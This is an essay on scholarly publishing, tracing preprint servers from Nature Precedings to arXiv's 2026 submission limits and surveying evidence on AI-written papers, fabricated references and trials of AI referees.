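### Nature Precedings and the later servers

Nature Publishing Group opened a preprint server called Nature Precedings in 2007. It accepted manuscripts, posters and presentations in biology, medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences without refereeing. In its first six months it posted 303 items, including 227 manuscripts. arXiv had received 400 papers in its first six months from one small part of physics, at a time when many scientists had never used the internet.

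The publisher of Nature Precedings stopped taking submissions in April 2012 and called the site "unsustainable as it was originally conceived". Retraction Watch's *Nature Precedings to stop accepting submissions next week after finding model “unsustainable”* (2012) includes a comment from Rebecca Lawrence of F1000, a rival publisher. She denied that the closure proved biologists would never use preprints, and pointed out that a preprint server was unlikely to make money for a commercial company. Lawrence had a competing service to promote, but later events support her.

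Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, launched bioRxiv for biology in 2013, and this time journals mostly did not resist. Cobb suggests several reasons, including biologists' growing frustration with slow publication and the example of arXiv. The most convincing is that hiring, promotion and funding still depended on which journals researchers published in, so preprints posed little threat to journals. By 2017 the NIH and two large British funders accepted preprints in grant applications, which gave biologists a career reason to post them.

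medRxiv followed for medicine in 2019, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic made speed matter far more than usual. Researchers posted a wave of preprints, but these were still only a fraction of the papers on the disease.

Very large open-access journals instead changed how papers were filtered. The Public Library of Science, which Varmus and two colleagues founded after the e-Biomed affair, started *PLOS ONE* in 2006. Its referees judge whether a study is sound and leave readers to decide whether it is important. A journal that charges a fee for each article earns more by accepting more. By the early 2010s *PLOS ONE* published tens of thousands of papers a year, and other publishers copied it. Its authors could have posted the same papers on a server for free, so they were presumably paying for refereeing and for a journal's name on their CVs.

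### Why journals kept designation

arXiv took over dissemination quickly because it replaced something physicists already did and saved them money. Odlyzko remarks that the main loser was the postal service, which had no say in what physics departments decided. Registration followed because the people who needed to agree on who was first were specialists who all read the same server. They could see the date and judge for themselves whether the details were there.

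Designation has to convince people outside the specialty. Ginsparg found that physics departments look at preprints when they hire, because recent preprints predict a candidate's future productivity better than older journal papers do. But someone has to be able to assess the work, and for tenure, departments also expect journal publications. Ginsparg also found that journals had published more than 80% of the high-energy physics papers posted from 2007 to 2014. Most of the rest were theses, lecture notes and conference papers that were never meant for a journal.

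Exceptional work is sometimes recognized without journal publication. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces, only on arXiv, and still won the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize, though he declined both. Experts had studied the proof for years by then, which rarely happens with an ordinary paper.

arXiv also stayed out of the business of judging papers. Ginsparg considered adding comments and ratings in the 1990s, but users told him to stick to dissemination, and in a 2016 survey many were still firmly against comments. Moderating arguments would have taken staff, and arXiv could grow cheaply only by automating as much as possible. *Scholarly mathematical communication at a crossroads*, written in 2002, doubts that serious peer review could fit into arXiv at all.

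Preprint servers and journals therefore had little to compete over. Ginsparg had not expected them to coexist for so long. He thinks scientists would still have had to create "something like journals" if preprint servers had come first.

### Cheaper distribution and cheaper writing

Photocopying, email and the web made papers cheaper to distribute, while AI makes them cheaper to write. Odlyzko estimated in the 1990s what a typical article cost, and in 2013 he still thought the figures reasonable. The last two columns of the table compare the web with AI.

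| Part of the cost | Odlyzko's estimate per article | Effect of the web | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's time | $20,000 | Small | Large cut |
| Referees' time | $4,000 | Small | Depends on whether AI can referee |
| Publisher's revenue | about $4,000 | Costs could fall, but prices mostly did not | Small |
| Library's own costs | about $8,000 | Large cut possible | Small |

The web did not greatly speed up growth in the number of papers. Odlyzko put growth in the number of articles at about 3% a year in 2013, roughly the rate of earlier decades, while mathematics submissions to arXiv were growing by about 15%. Most of arXiv's growth in mathematics must therefore have come from papers that people would have written anyway.

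AI could make papers much cheaper to write. If it cut the author's share of the cost tenfold, from $20,000 to $2,000, the $4,000 spent on refereeing would go from a fifth of the cost of writing to twice that cost. Authors would have little reason to hold back a weak paper, and each paper would still take just as much of a referee's time.

The number of papers researchers can read is also limited. In 1995 Odlyzko pointed out that if researchers each read *x* papers a year and write *y*, the average paper gets *x*/*y* readers, however many researchers there are. If everyone reads 100 papers and writes 4, the average paper gets 25 readers. If AI lets everyone write 20 and nobody reads more, the average falls to 5. Software that reads and summarises papers might raise *x*, but we can't tell by how much from the history of preprints.

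Some lessons do carry over. Physicists have had free, fast preprints for 35 years without giving up journals, further evidence that designation changes slowly. New tools spread fastest when they replace a chore people already do. An AI referee that saves overworked editors time fits this pattern much better than a structured record, because authors would have to learn a new way of reporting research. Publishers may well use AI to strengthen their position, as they used the web to sell bundles of journals.

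Journals' power to refuse papers is less effective against AI writing. The editors in Vienna could enforce their ban because every memo went out openly to hundreds of people, but an editor today often can't tell whether a language model wrote a submission. Reputation may also restrain authors less. Ginsparg explains that serious researchers take great care before posting on arXiv because their mistakes stay there for everyone to see. That matters much less to someone who can produce a paper in an afternoon and has no reputation to protect.

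The peaceful division of labour between arXiv and journals is the least useful precedent for mass AI writing. arXiv took over one of the journals' jobs and gave referees almost no extra work, whereas AI-written papers add work for both journal referees and arXiv moderators.

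## Counts of AI-written papers and the limits set by preprint servers

arXiv's submissions nearly doubled in the two years to September 2026. Before that they had taken about seven and a half years to double, and rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris. At the older pace, September 2026 would have brought roughly 24,700 submissions instead of 40,363, so about 15,600 came on top of the trend. That is a fair measure of the surge but only a rough guide to AI writing, since models also help with papers that people would have written anyway.

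Artificial intelligence research has grown much faster than the rest. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's cs.AI category rose more than sixfold in the same two years. Gault (2026), writing for the technology site 404 Media, attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole, which can hardly be right. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimates that arXiv posted about 153,000 computer science papers in 2025, or nearly 13,000 a month. If submissions had risen sixfold from even half that rate, computer science would make up nearly all of arXiv, with very little physics or mathematics.

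arXiv's monthly count of mathematics papers also rose 56%, from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. The machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML have reported surges of submissions that seem to have had little human oversight, according to The Next Web.

### How researchers estimate AI writing

Nobody can count AI-written papers directly, because most authors don't say how they wrote the text. Researchers either estimate the share of AI text across a whole literature or run a detector on one paper at a time.

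The literature-wide method relies on words that models use more often than people do. Researchers measure how often each word appears in papers from before ChatGPT, and how often it appears when a model writes similar text. They then treat the current literature as a mixture of the two:

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

α is the share of AI text. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 5% of AI abstracts, and now appears in 2% of all abstracts. Then α is (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%. In practice the calculation uses many words at once and finds the α that best fits all of them. The version that Elazar and Antoniak used, called Alpha, uses adjectives.

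Alpha can't be used to identify individual AI-written papers, and even its estimate of the total can be wrong. Elazar and Antoniak tested it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when almost none of the text should have been AI-written. The estimated share was 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for review papers, which summarise a field instead of reporting new results. Reviews apparently used some of the vocabulary found in AI text before the models did.

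Elazar and Antoniak therefore applied a standard correction, borrowed from medical screening:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

With a false positive rate of 13.1% and no false negatives, a measured share of 20% falls to about 8% after correction. The correction assumes a constant false positive rate, but the rate may change over time because people pick up words from the models, newer models write differently from the ones used for calibration, and authors can edit out the telltale words.

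Single-paper detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text. Elazar and Antoniak used a commercial one, Pangram, on 100 papers a month from each field. Pangram's developers reported an error rate below 1%, and it flagged none of the papers from 2020 to 2022. This is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags human-written papers, at least from that period, but it doesn't show how much AI text Pangram misses. A flag also doesn't show whether an author had a model invent the paper or polish the English.

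Using even a very good detector to punish people is risky at arXiv's scale. If people wrote 30,000 of September's submissions and a detector mistook 1% of them for AI writing, 300 papers would wrongly come under suspicion that month.

### Review papers and all the others

Elazar and Antoniak wanted to test arXiv's reasons for restricting computer science reviews. They used a language model to separate reviews from other papers, counting position papers (arguments about what a field should do) as reviews. They then ran both detection methods on the titles and abstracts.

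| Computer science papers on arXiv | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Alpha (corrected) | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, Alpha (corrected) | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

The two methods give quite different levels of AI text, especially for reviews, but both show that it is rising and that reviews contain more of it than other papers do. However, there are far fewer reviews than other papers. Using Pangram's rates, Elazar and Antoniak estimate that arXiv posted 4,783 AI-written reviews in computer science in 2025 and 26,801 other AI-written papers, almost six times as many.

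"AI-written" is too strong a term for many of these papers. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them. Many authors evidently use a model for the abstract and write most of the paper themselves. Applying the full-text results to the 2025 totals gives about 2,400 reviews and 15,900 other papers. The second number is still at least six times the first, so the finding holds even if the totals are much too high.

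These papers had already passed moderation, so the share among all submissions is probably higher. Elazar and Antoniak asked arXiv for data on everything submitted but did not get it.

### Fabricated references

Language models sometimes invent references to papers that do not exist. Unlike style, this leaves evidence that anyone can check.

The best-known figures come from a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who reported that 1 biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. According to a statement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one co-author works, the sample consisted of about 2.5 million articles from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026. It contained no arXiv papers, although the figures are often quoted in discussions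 of arXiv.

Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They used each reference's identifier to look up the official record and compared it with the details given in the citing paper. When the two didn't match, they searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed the reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of them.

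The rise was steep, although the figure of 1 in 277 covers only the first seven weeks of 2026. The figure for all of 2025 was 1 in 458. Most of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, which looks more like carelessness than wholesale invention, but one 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 fake references out of 30. Topaz and colleagues also found groups of papers that looked like the work of paper mills, and they could not determine how much of the increase came from AI.

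The absolute numbers are probably much too low. The system was right about 91% of the references it flagged as fabricated, but Practical Neurology notes that the researchers left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not measure how many fabrications they missed. Invented papers are presumably less likely than real ones to have an identifier.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) used a different method and got far higher numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tried to match the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, PubMed Central and SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27%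 in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN.

The arXiv papers in their data have about 30 references each, so 0.39% means about one fabricated reference for every eight or nine papers. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in over three years. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references they could not find anywhere, so their count is close to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues infer a total, which would be too high if titles became harder to match after 2022 for reasons other than fabrication.

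Software errors can also look like fabricated citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines an earlier estimate for AI survey papers and traces all the apparent evidence of fabrication to errors by the software that read the PDFs. The software had run identifiers into the following text, dropped the spaces in titles and mistaken fragments of tables for references. Such errors are less likely to affect the results of Zhao and colleagues, who read most arXiv bibliographies from the source files and subtracted a baseline. Both large studies found the sharpest rise from the middle of 2024, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the trend.

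The fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references don't match rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by 3.6 points. The authors tend to be newcomers. In about a third of the arXiv papers with fabricated references, the last author listed had no earlier publications.

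Neither moderators nor referees catch most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that these were several times as common in 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv as in accepted papers, but they estimate that moderators, who aren't asked to check references, still let 78.8% of the fabricated ones through. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

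Conferences have the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 contained at least one fabricated reference. Half of those came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the meetings, where the referees were specialists in the technology that produces these errors.

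A fake reference proves that nobody checked that citation, though the paper's results may still be correct. The University of Eastern Finland reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected medical papers. Checking references is a small, easily automated part of validation, but a journal's approval currently adds very little assurance that it was done.

### Whether quality fell as volume rose

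AI seems to let some researchers write considerably more papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues followed authors on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN from 2018 to June 2024. They counted an author as an AI user from the first month their word-frequency method flagged one of the author's abstracts, then compared that author's output with that of similar authors who were never flagged. AI use was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3% on bioRxiv, which makes sense if models save the most time for people writing in a second language.

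The size of this effect is in dispute. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argue in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) that the method would find an increase even if AI had no effect on output. The months before an author's first flagged paper contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to contain fewer papers overall. Later months have no such restriction, so output appears to jump. Renault and colleagues found the same pattern when they flagged papers at random, flagged neutral keywords, or used only data from before ChatGPT.

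The reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), argues that the random test was biased towards finding an effect. After the team adjusted the random flags to appear as often as the real ones, the increase was still substantially larger for real AI use than for the random flags. The reply also notes that the original paper had warned against reading the figures as cause and effect. Some of the 36% is therefore probably an artefact, but it is unclear how much. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports that authors whose AI use rose most published only "slightly more" papers after ChatGPT.

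The evidence on quality is more indirect. Kusumegi and colleagues scored each preprint's prose for complexity, based on sentence and word length, and checked whether the preprint had reached a refereed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication for papers with no sign of AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

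Editors and readers have long used good prose as a quick sign of careful work, so this finding mainly concerns how they filter papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would cancel some of the benefit to outsiders. One clear advantage they found is that AI users cite more books and more recent work.

None of this shows that the average paper got worse. Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) in July that arXiv's rejection rate had risen and that the number of submissions on hold had risen even faster. That could reflect worse papers, stricter checking or both. arXiv is certainly receiving more bad papers, but it may also be receiving more good ones. The output data stop in mid-2024, before agents could carry out much of a research project, so they probably understate AI's current effect on output.

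### arXiv's rules of 2025 and 2026

arXiv has responded with four restrictions in a year. They began on 31 October 2025, when its computer science section stopped considering reviews and position papers unless a journal or conference had already refereed and accepted them, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced on arXiv's blog. arXiv was by then receiving hundreds of reviews a month and, according to 404 Media, explained that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". It described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

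Elazar and Antoniak object that if arXiv wanted to save moderators' time, it restricted the smaller group of papers. The rule also affects some subjects far more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49.2% of the category Computers & Society but only 2.4% of Computer Vision. The rule still has some merit, because reviews are more likely to be AI-written and a server built for new results loses less by turning them away. But it shifts the work of vetting these papers to journal referees, who are already short of time, and makes arXiv depend on journals for a judgement it didn't previously need.

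A university email address used to be enough for a first submission to arXiv. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, newcomers can still get automatic endorsement if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted, according to arXiv's help page *Math Endorsement*.

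This resembles the Royal Society's old requirement that a fellow present each paper, which worked until too many authors were strangers to the fellows. The modern version is easy to run and makes fake accounts harder to create. It also disadvantages honest researchers who know nobody in the field, including some whom AI has helped to write good English.

In May 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references, a chatbot's comments left in the text, or a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. A moderator reports the evidence, a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. Authors may still use AI if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result. The Next Web calls this the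 first formal penalty for such papers by a major preprint platform.

Early reports suggested that a banned author would need journal acceptance for every later paper. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the requirement applies only in some cases and typically ends after three refereed papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, with exceptions for people listed without their knowledge and for collaborations with thousands of members.

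The ban avoids the hardest problem with detectors because it punishes carelessness that a person can verify, without judging style. It will miss anyone careful enough to delete the chatbot's comments. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity specialists welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) finds that tools for checking references vary in how well they work, which is another reason to have a person confirm each case before banning anyone.

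### The two-paper limit

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Moderators had previously restricted only people who submitted at an obviously unusual rate. The limit applies in every subject, and rejected papers count towards it.

arXiv's main argument is fairness. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich said that "a relatively small proportion of authors" submit many low-quality papers and use up moderators' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who slice one study into several papers. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

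Prachee Avasthi, a biologist and advocate of preprints, published a long objection the next day and disclosed that Claude had helped her draft it. She argues that arXiv has tied the pace of science to its volunteers' spare time. She says someone with agents running analyses overnight can honestly produce more than two papers' worth of results a month, and these are often the people she most wants to see working in the open. If a few authors cause the trouble, she writes, arXiv should act against them and leave everyone else alone.

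Avasthi also thinks the limit won't stop the people it targets. Only the person who uploads a paper uses up an allowance, so a paper mill can rotate submitters. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same. The limit may instead restrict honest authors who follow the rules more literally, such as a student posting several thesis chapters or a laboratory that finishes three papers together. Rejections also count toward the limit, which gives authors a reason to hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down.

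Some of these objections weaken when the rules are taken together. A paper mill that rotates submitters needs more accounts, and since January each new one has needed an endorsement or a previous joint paper. A laboratory with three finished papers can have three members submit one each. The limit therefore restricts people working alone with agents the most. They may be spammers or the sort of researcher Avasthi has in mind, and it applies to both alike.

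The limit also delays registration. An author who gets a third result in the same month, and has no co-author to submit it, has to wait before arXiv will date the claim. In a competitive field, a rival could claim the result first.

Avasthi would put the effort into better tools. Real research usually produces records such as data, code, instrument readings and successive drafts, and she proposes that papers linked to these records go through quickly while the rest wait for closer inspection. Software could check whether the statistics follow from the data and whether the methods support the claims. This is a better test than counting papers because it assesses the work itself. It suits experimental science more than mathematics or theoretical physics, where there may be little to attach except the argument. AI agents also routinely produce code and logs, so the records may soon become easier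 to fake.

Sigurðsson's experience suggests that such tools would take time to arrive. He told CERN Courier that the difficulty is in testing tools and putting them into regular use, rather than in coming up with ideas, and that each tool has a short useful life because the AI changes and authors adapt. Avasthi could fairly reply that arXiv has set no conditions for lifting the limit. If the tools keep going out of date, a stopgap meant to last until they are ready could stay in place for years.

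The three earlier rules did not stop the growth. Mathematics submissions rose by more than half after newcomers began to need endorsements, and arXiv's total reached its record in September, four months after the one-year ban. Growth might have been faster without the rules. From October 2026, the monthly totals depend on both the limit and how much people write, so a fall could just mean that authors are saving papers for the next month or posting them elsewhere.

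## Experiments with AI referees

An AI referee can write a report on a paper for less than a dollar, so it could relieve the shortage of referees if its reports are good enough. Researchers have tested models on finding errors, which is part of validation, on judging a paper's importance, which is part of filtration, and on predicting whether a conference will accept a paper. Success at predicting acceptance is easier to measure, but acceptance depends on both soundness and importance. The best models are now good at finding errors but much less reliable at judging importance.

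### How reliable human referees are

Human referees miss most planted errors. In one test, researchers gave 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers to which they had added nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the referees found 2.6 on average, or about 29%. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the three papers in the test.

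Referees also disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014 and 2021 two NeurIPS committees independently assessed about 10% of the conference's submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recount. Pure chance would do worse. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers at random, the second rejects three-quarters of the first one's choices. The NeurIPS committees also agreed on most rejections, so only about 25% of all decisions differed in 2014, by the count in Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*

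### Finding planted errors

Four studies from 2026 repeated the *BMJ* test with AI referees, planting errors in real papers and counting how many each system reported. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, planted 783 errors in papers from AAAI, a large AI conference. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered eight arXiv fields, from econometrics to genomics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints.

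| Study | Best system found | A weaker system found |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 64% | 43% (a model with one plain instruction) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 72% | 60% (the same model with one plain instruction) |
| Litvak | 71% | 30% (a commercial tool) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 71% | 12% (a leading model with a one-sentence instruction) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81% | 11% (the same model and instruction) |

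These figures aren't directly comparable with the 29% for human referees, because none of the four studies had people review its altered papers. The score also depends on how hard the errors are to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and he had to write subtler ones. Still, the gap is wide, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so a good AI referee very probably catches more errors of this kind than a typical human report does.

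An AI referee's set-up matters as much as its model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report, and the models found between 12% and 61% of the astrophysics errors. Claude Code, an AI agent, found 29% with the short request and 61% with detailed instructions. It wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations when it had the detailed instructions but none when it had the short request, although its tools were the same. Readers who know only that a journal uses "AI review" therefore know very little about how good the checking is.

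In two of the studies, the researchers also tested their own products. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, came first in astrophysics. Nguyen and colleagues' system, OpenAIReview, won their comparison; it comes from a University of Chicago lab, not OpenAI. A plausible reason for Skepthical's lead is that it has to open the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. Opening the cited papers gave it no advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature already.

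Missing information is the hardest thing for these systems to detect. Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and every exclusion. A careful referee would ask about this omission, because authors who leave out unfavourable measures can make a chance result look real.

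False alarms waste authors' and referees' time, and Litvak did not count them. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their systems on unaltered copies, and for most systems fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. But Skepthical's own mathematics checker judged 30% of the objections to the mathematics false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, though some of those may have been right. When Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview to the public, users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. Most complaints were about false alarms and nitpicking.

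### Experts' ratings of human and AI reports

Kim and colleagues made the fairest direct comparison with human referees. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the published referee reports, and had three models review the manuscripts as first submitted. They split the reports into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

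| Referee | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human referee, but their correct points mattered more. Only GPT-5.2's overall lead over the best human was statistically clear. Part of that lead may come from the study limiting each model to five criticisms per paper, while the human reports averaged about nine. Listing typos as well lowers a referee's percentage without making the report worse. When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

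About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human referee had raised, and 82% of those were correct. But the three models together made only 46% of the human referees' criticisms, so an editor who replaced all the human referees with models would lose about half of them. The models often lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of long papers with supplementary files, or treated small issues as serious.

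### Real errors in mathematics papers

Planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make. Mathematicians can look for real errors more easily than most scientists can, because a single counterexample proves a theorem false as stated.

In a study for MathArena, Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich and four colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded the error. The study compared 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 with 137 from August and September 2026. Gehrunger described the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts.

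| Worst problem found | Before August 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Gap in the literal wording, but clear intent | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The rise in papers with no counterexample is too large to be due to chance. The fall in major errors is less certain, because only two of the 137 papers (1.46%) had them, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate.

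Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason is that authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds, as many colleagues say they do. If so, authors are already doing part of the validation before submission, without any journal organising it. Gehrunger also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model helped to write, which would mean some of the errors are still there. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged AI use.

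Other causes are possible. Mathematics submissions are rising so fast that the newer papers may come from different authors and subjects. Someone may also have pointed out errors in the older papers online, where the model could have learned about them. Researchers could help separate these explanations by running the same check on successive drafts of the same papers and having people check a sample of those that pass.

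A search for counterexamples also can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem. For example, *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of a theorem Castillo-Ramirez had published in 2023, but the theorem still seems to hold.

Castillo-Ramirez has used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. The mathematical objections in Zubeldia and colleagues' test were right far less often, but Castillo-Ramirez's sample was tiny and the model was newer. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, and a clean result gives much less assurance than a formal proof in Lean. But a mathematician can often confirm a specific objection in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Castillo-Ramirez therefore proposes that journals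 offer an AI check at submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objections, which would save referees time.

### Judging importance

There is no agreed measure of a paper's importance, so researchers usually compare referees' scores with citations, and the results conflict. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), human scores for 126 conference papers had a correlation of 0.568 with citations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best AI method, which scored papers in groups of five, reached 0.380, while scoring them one at a time gave only 0.238. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that one AI model did better than human referees, but both correlations were very weak (0.21 and 0.14).

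Measuring by citations favours the human referees in this comparison, because their scores help decide which papers a conference accepts, and acceptance brings readers and citations. The group method still had a correlation of 0.304 with citations after the researchers controlled for the human scores, so it apparently picks up something the referees missed.

Nguyen and colleagues instead counted an AI referee's comments, assuming that weaker papers get more. Given one strong and one weak paper, their best system made more comments on the weak one 83% of the time. This was an easy version of the task because they chose papers from the two extremes, such as the most cited papers and rejected papers that never found a publisher. The papers also dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have already learned which ones became well known.

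Most of this evidence comes from machine learning, where conferences publish their referees' scores. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reviews research that found the agreement between AI scores and citations varies a good deal across other fields. For now, AI could help an editor or reader set aside obviously weak papers, but there is little evidence that it can pick the few papers in a field that most deserve attention.

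### Predicting acceptance

The strongest comparison comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026). It covers 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, each with at least one human-written and one AI-written review, and averages the human and AI scores separately for each paper. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher human average about 82% of the time and the higher AI average about 71% of the time. Some of that gap may exist because committee members ignored reviews that looked AI-written.

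AI scores are also too coarse for close decisions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR submissions. The models could distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones, but they couldn't distinguish papers chosen for a talk from those given only a poster. Two openly available models did far worse in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). Human referees gave clear rejections an average score of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, but the models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2 when they read only the text.

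Perfect prediction would be a strange goal, because a model that matched one NeurIPS committee exactly would also reproduce the decisions that a second committee disagreed with.

### Trials at ICLR and AAAI

In October and November 2024, during refereeing for its 2025 conference, ICLR ran a randomised trial in which AI commented on the referees' reports rather than on the papers. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback from a chain of five language models. The feedback asked referees to make vague criticisms specific, pointed them to passages that answered their questions, and flagged rude remarks. One referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The feedback pointed to the table with the answer, and the referee asked about a newer version of Llama instead.

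Of the referees who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, although Thakkar and colleagues had picked those cases from reviews whose referees adopted most of the advice. Acceptance rates were 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that chance could explain. So AI feedback made some reports more useful to authors, but it gave the referees slightly more work.

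AAAI went further for its 2026 conference and added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. Biswas and colleagues, who ran the trial, produced all the reviews in less than a day with computing that OpenAI donated. The AI reviews did not include scores or replace any human referees.

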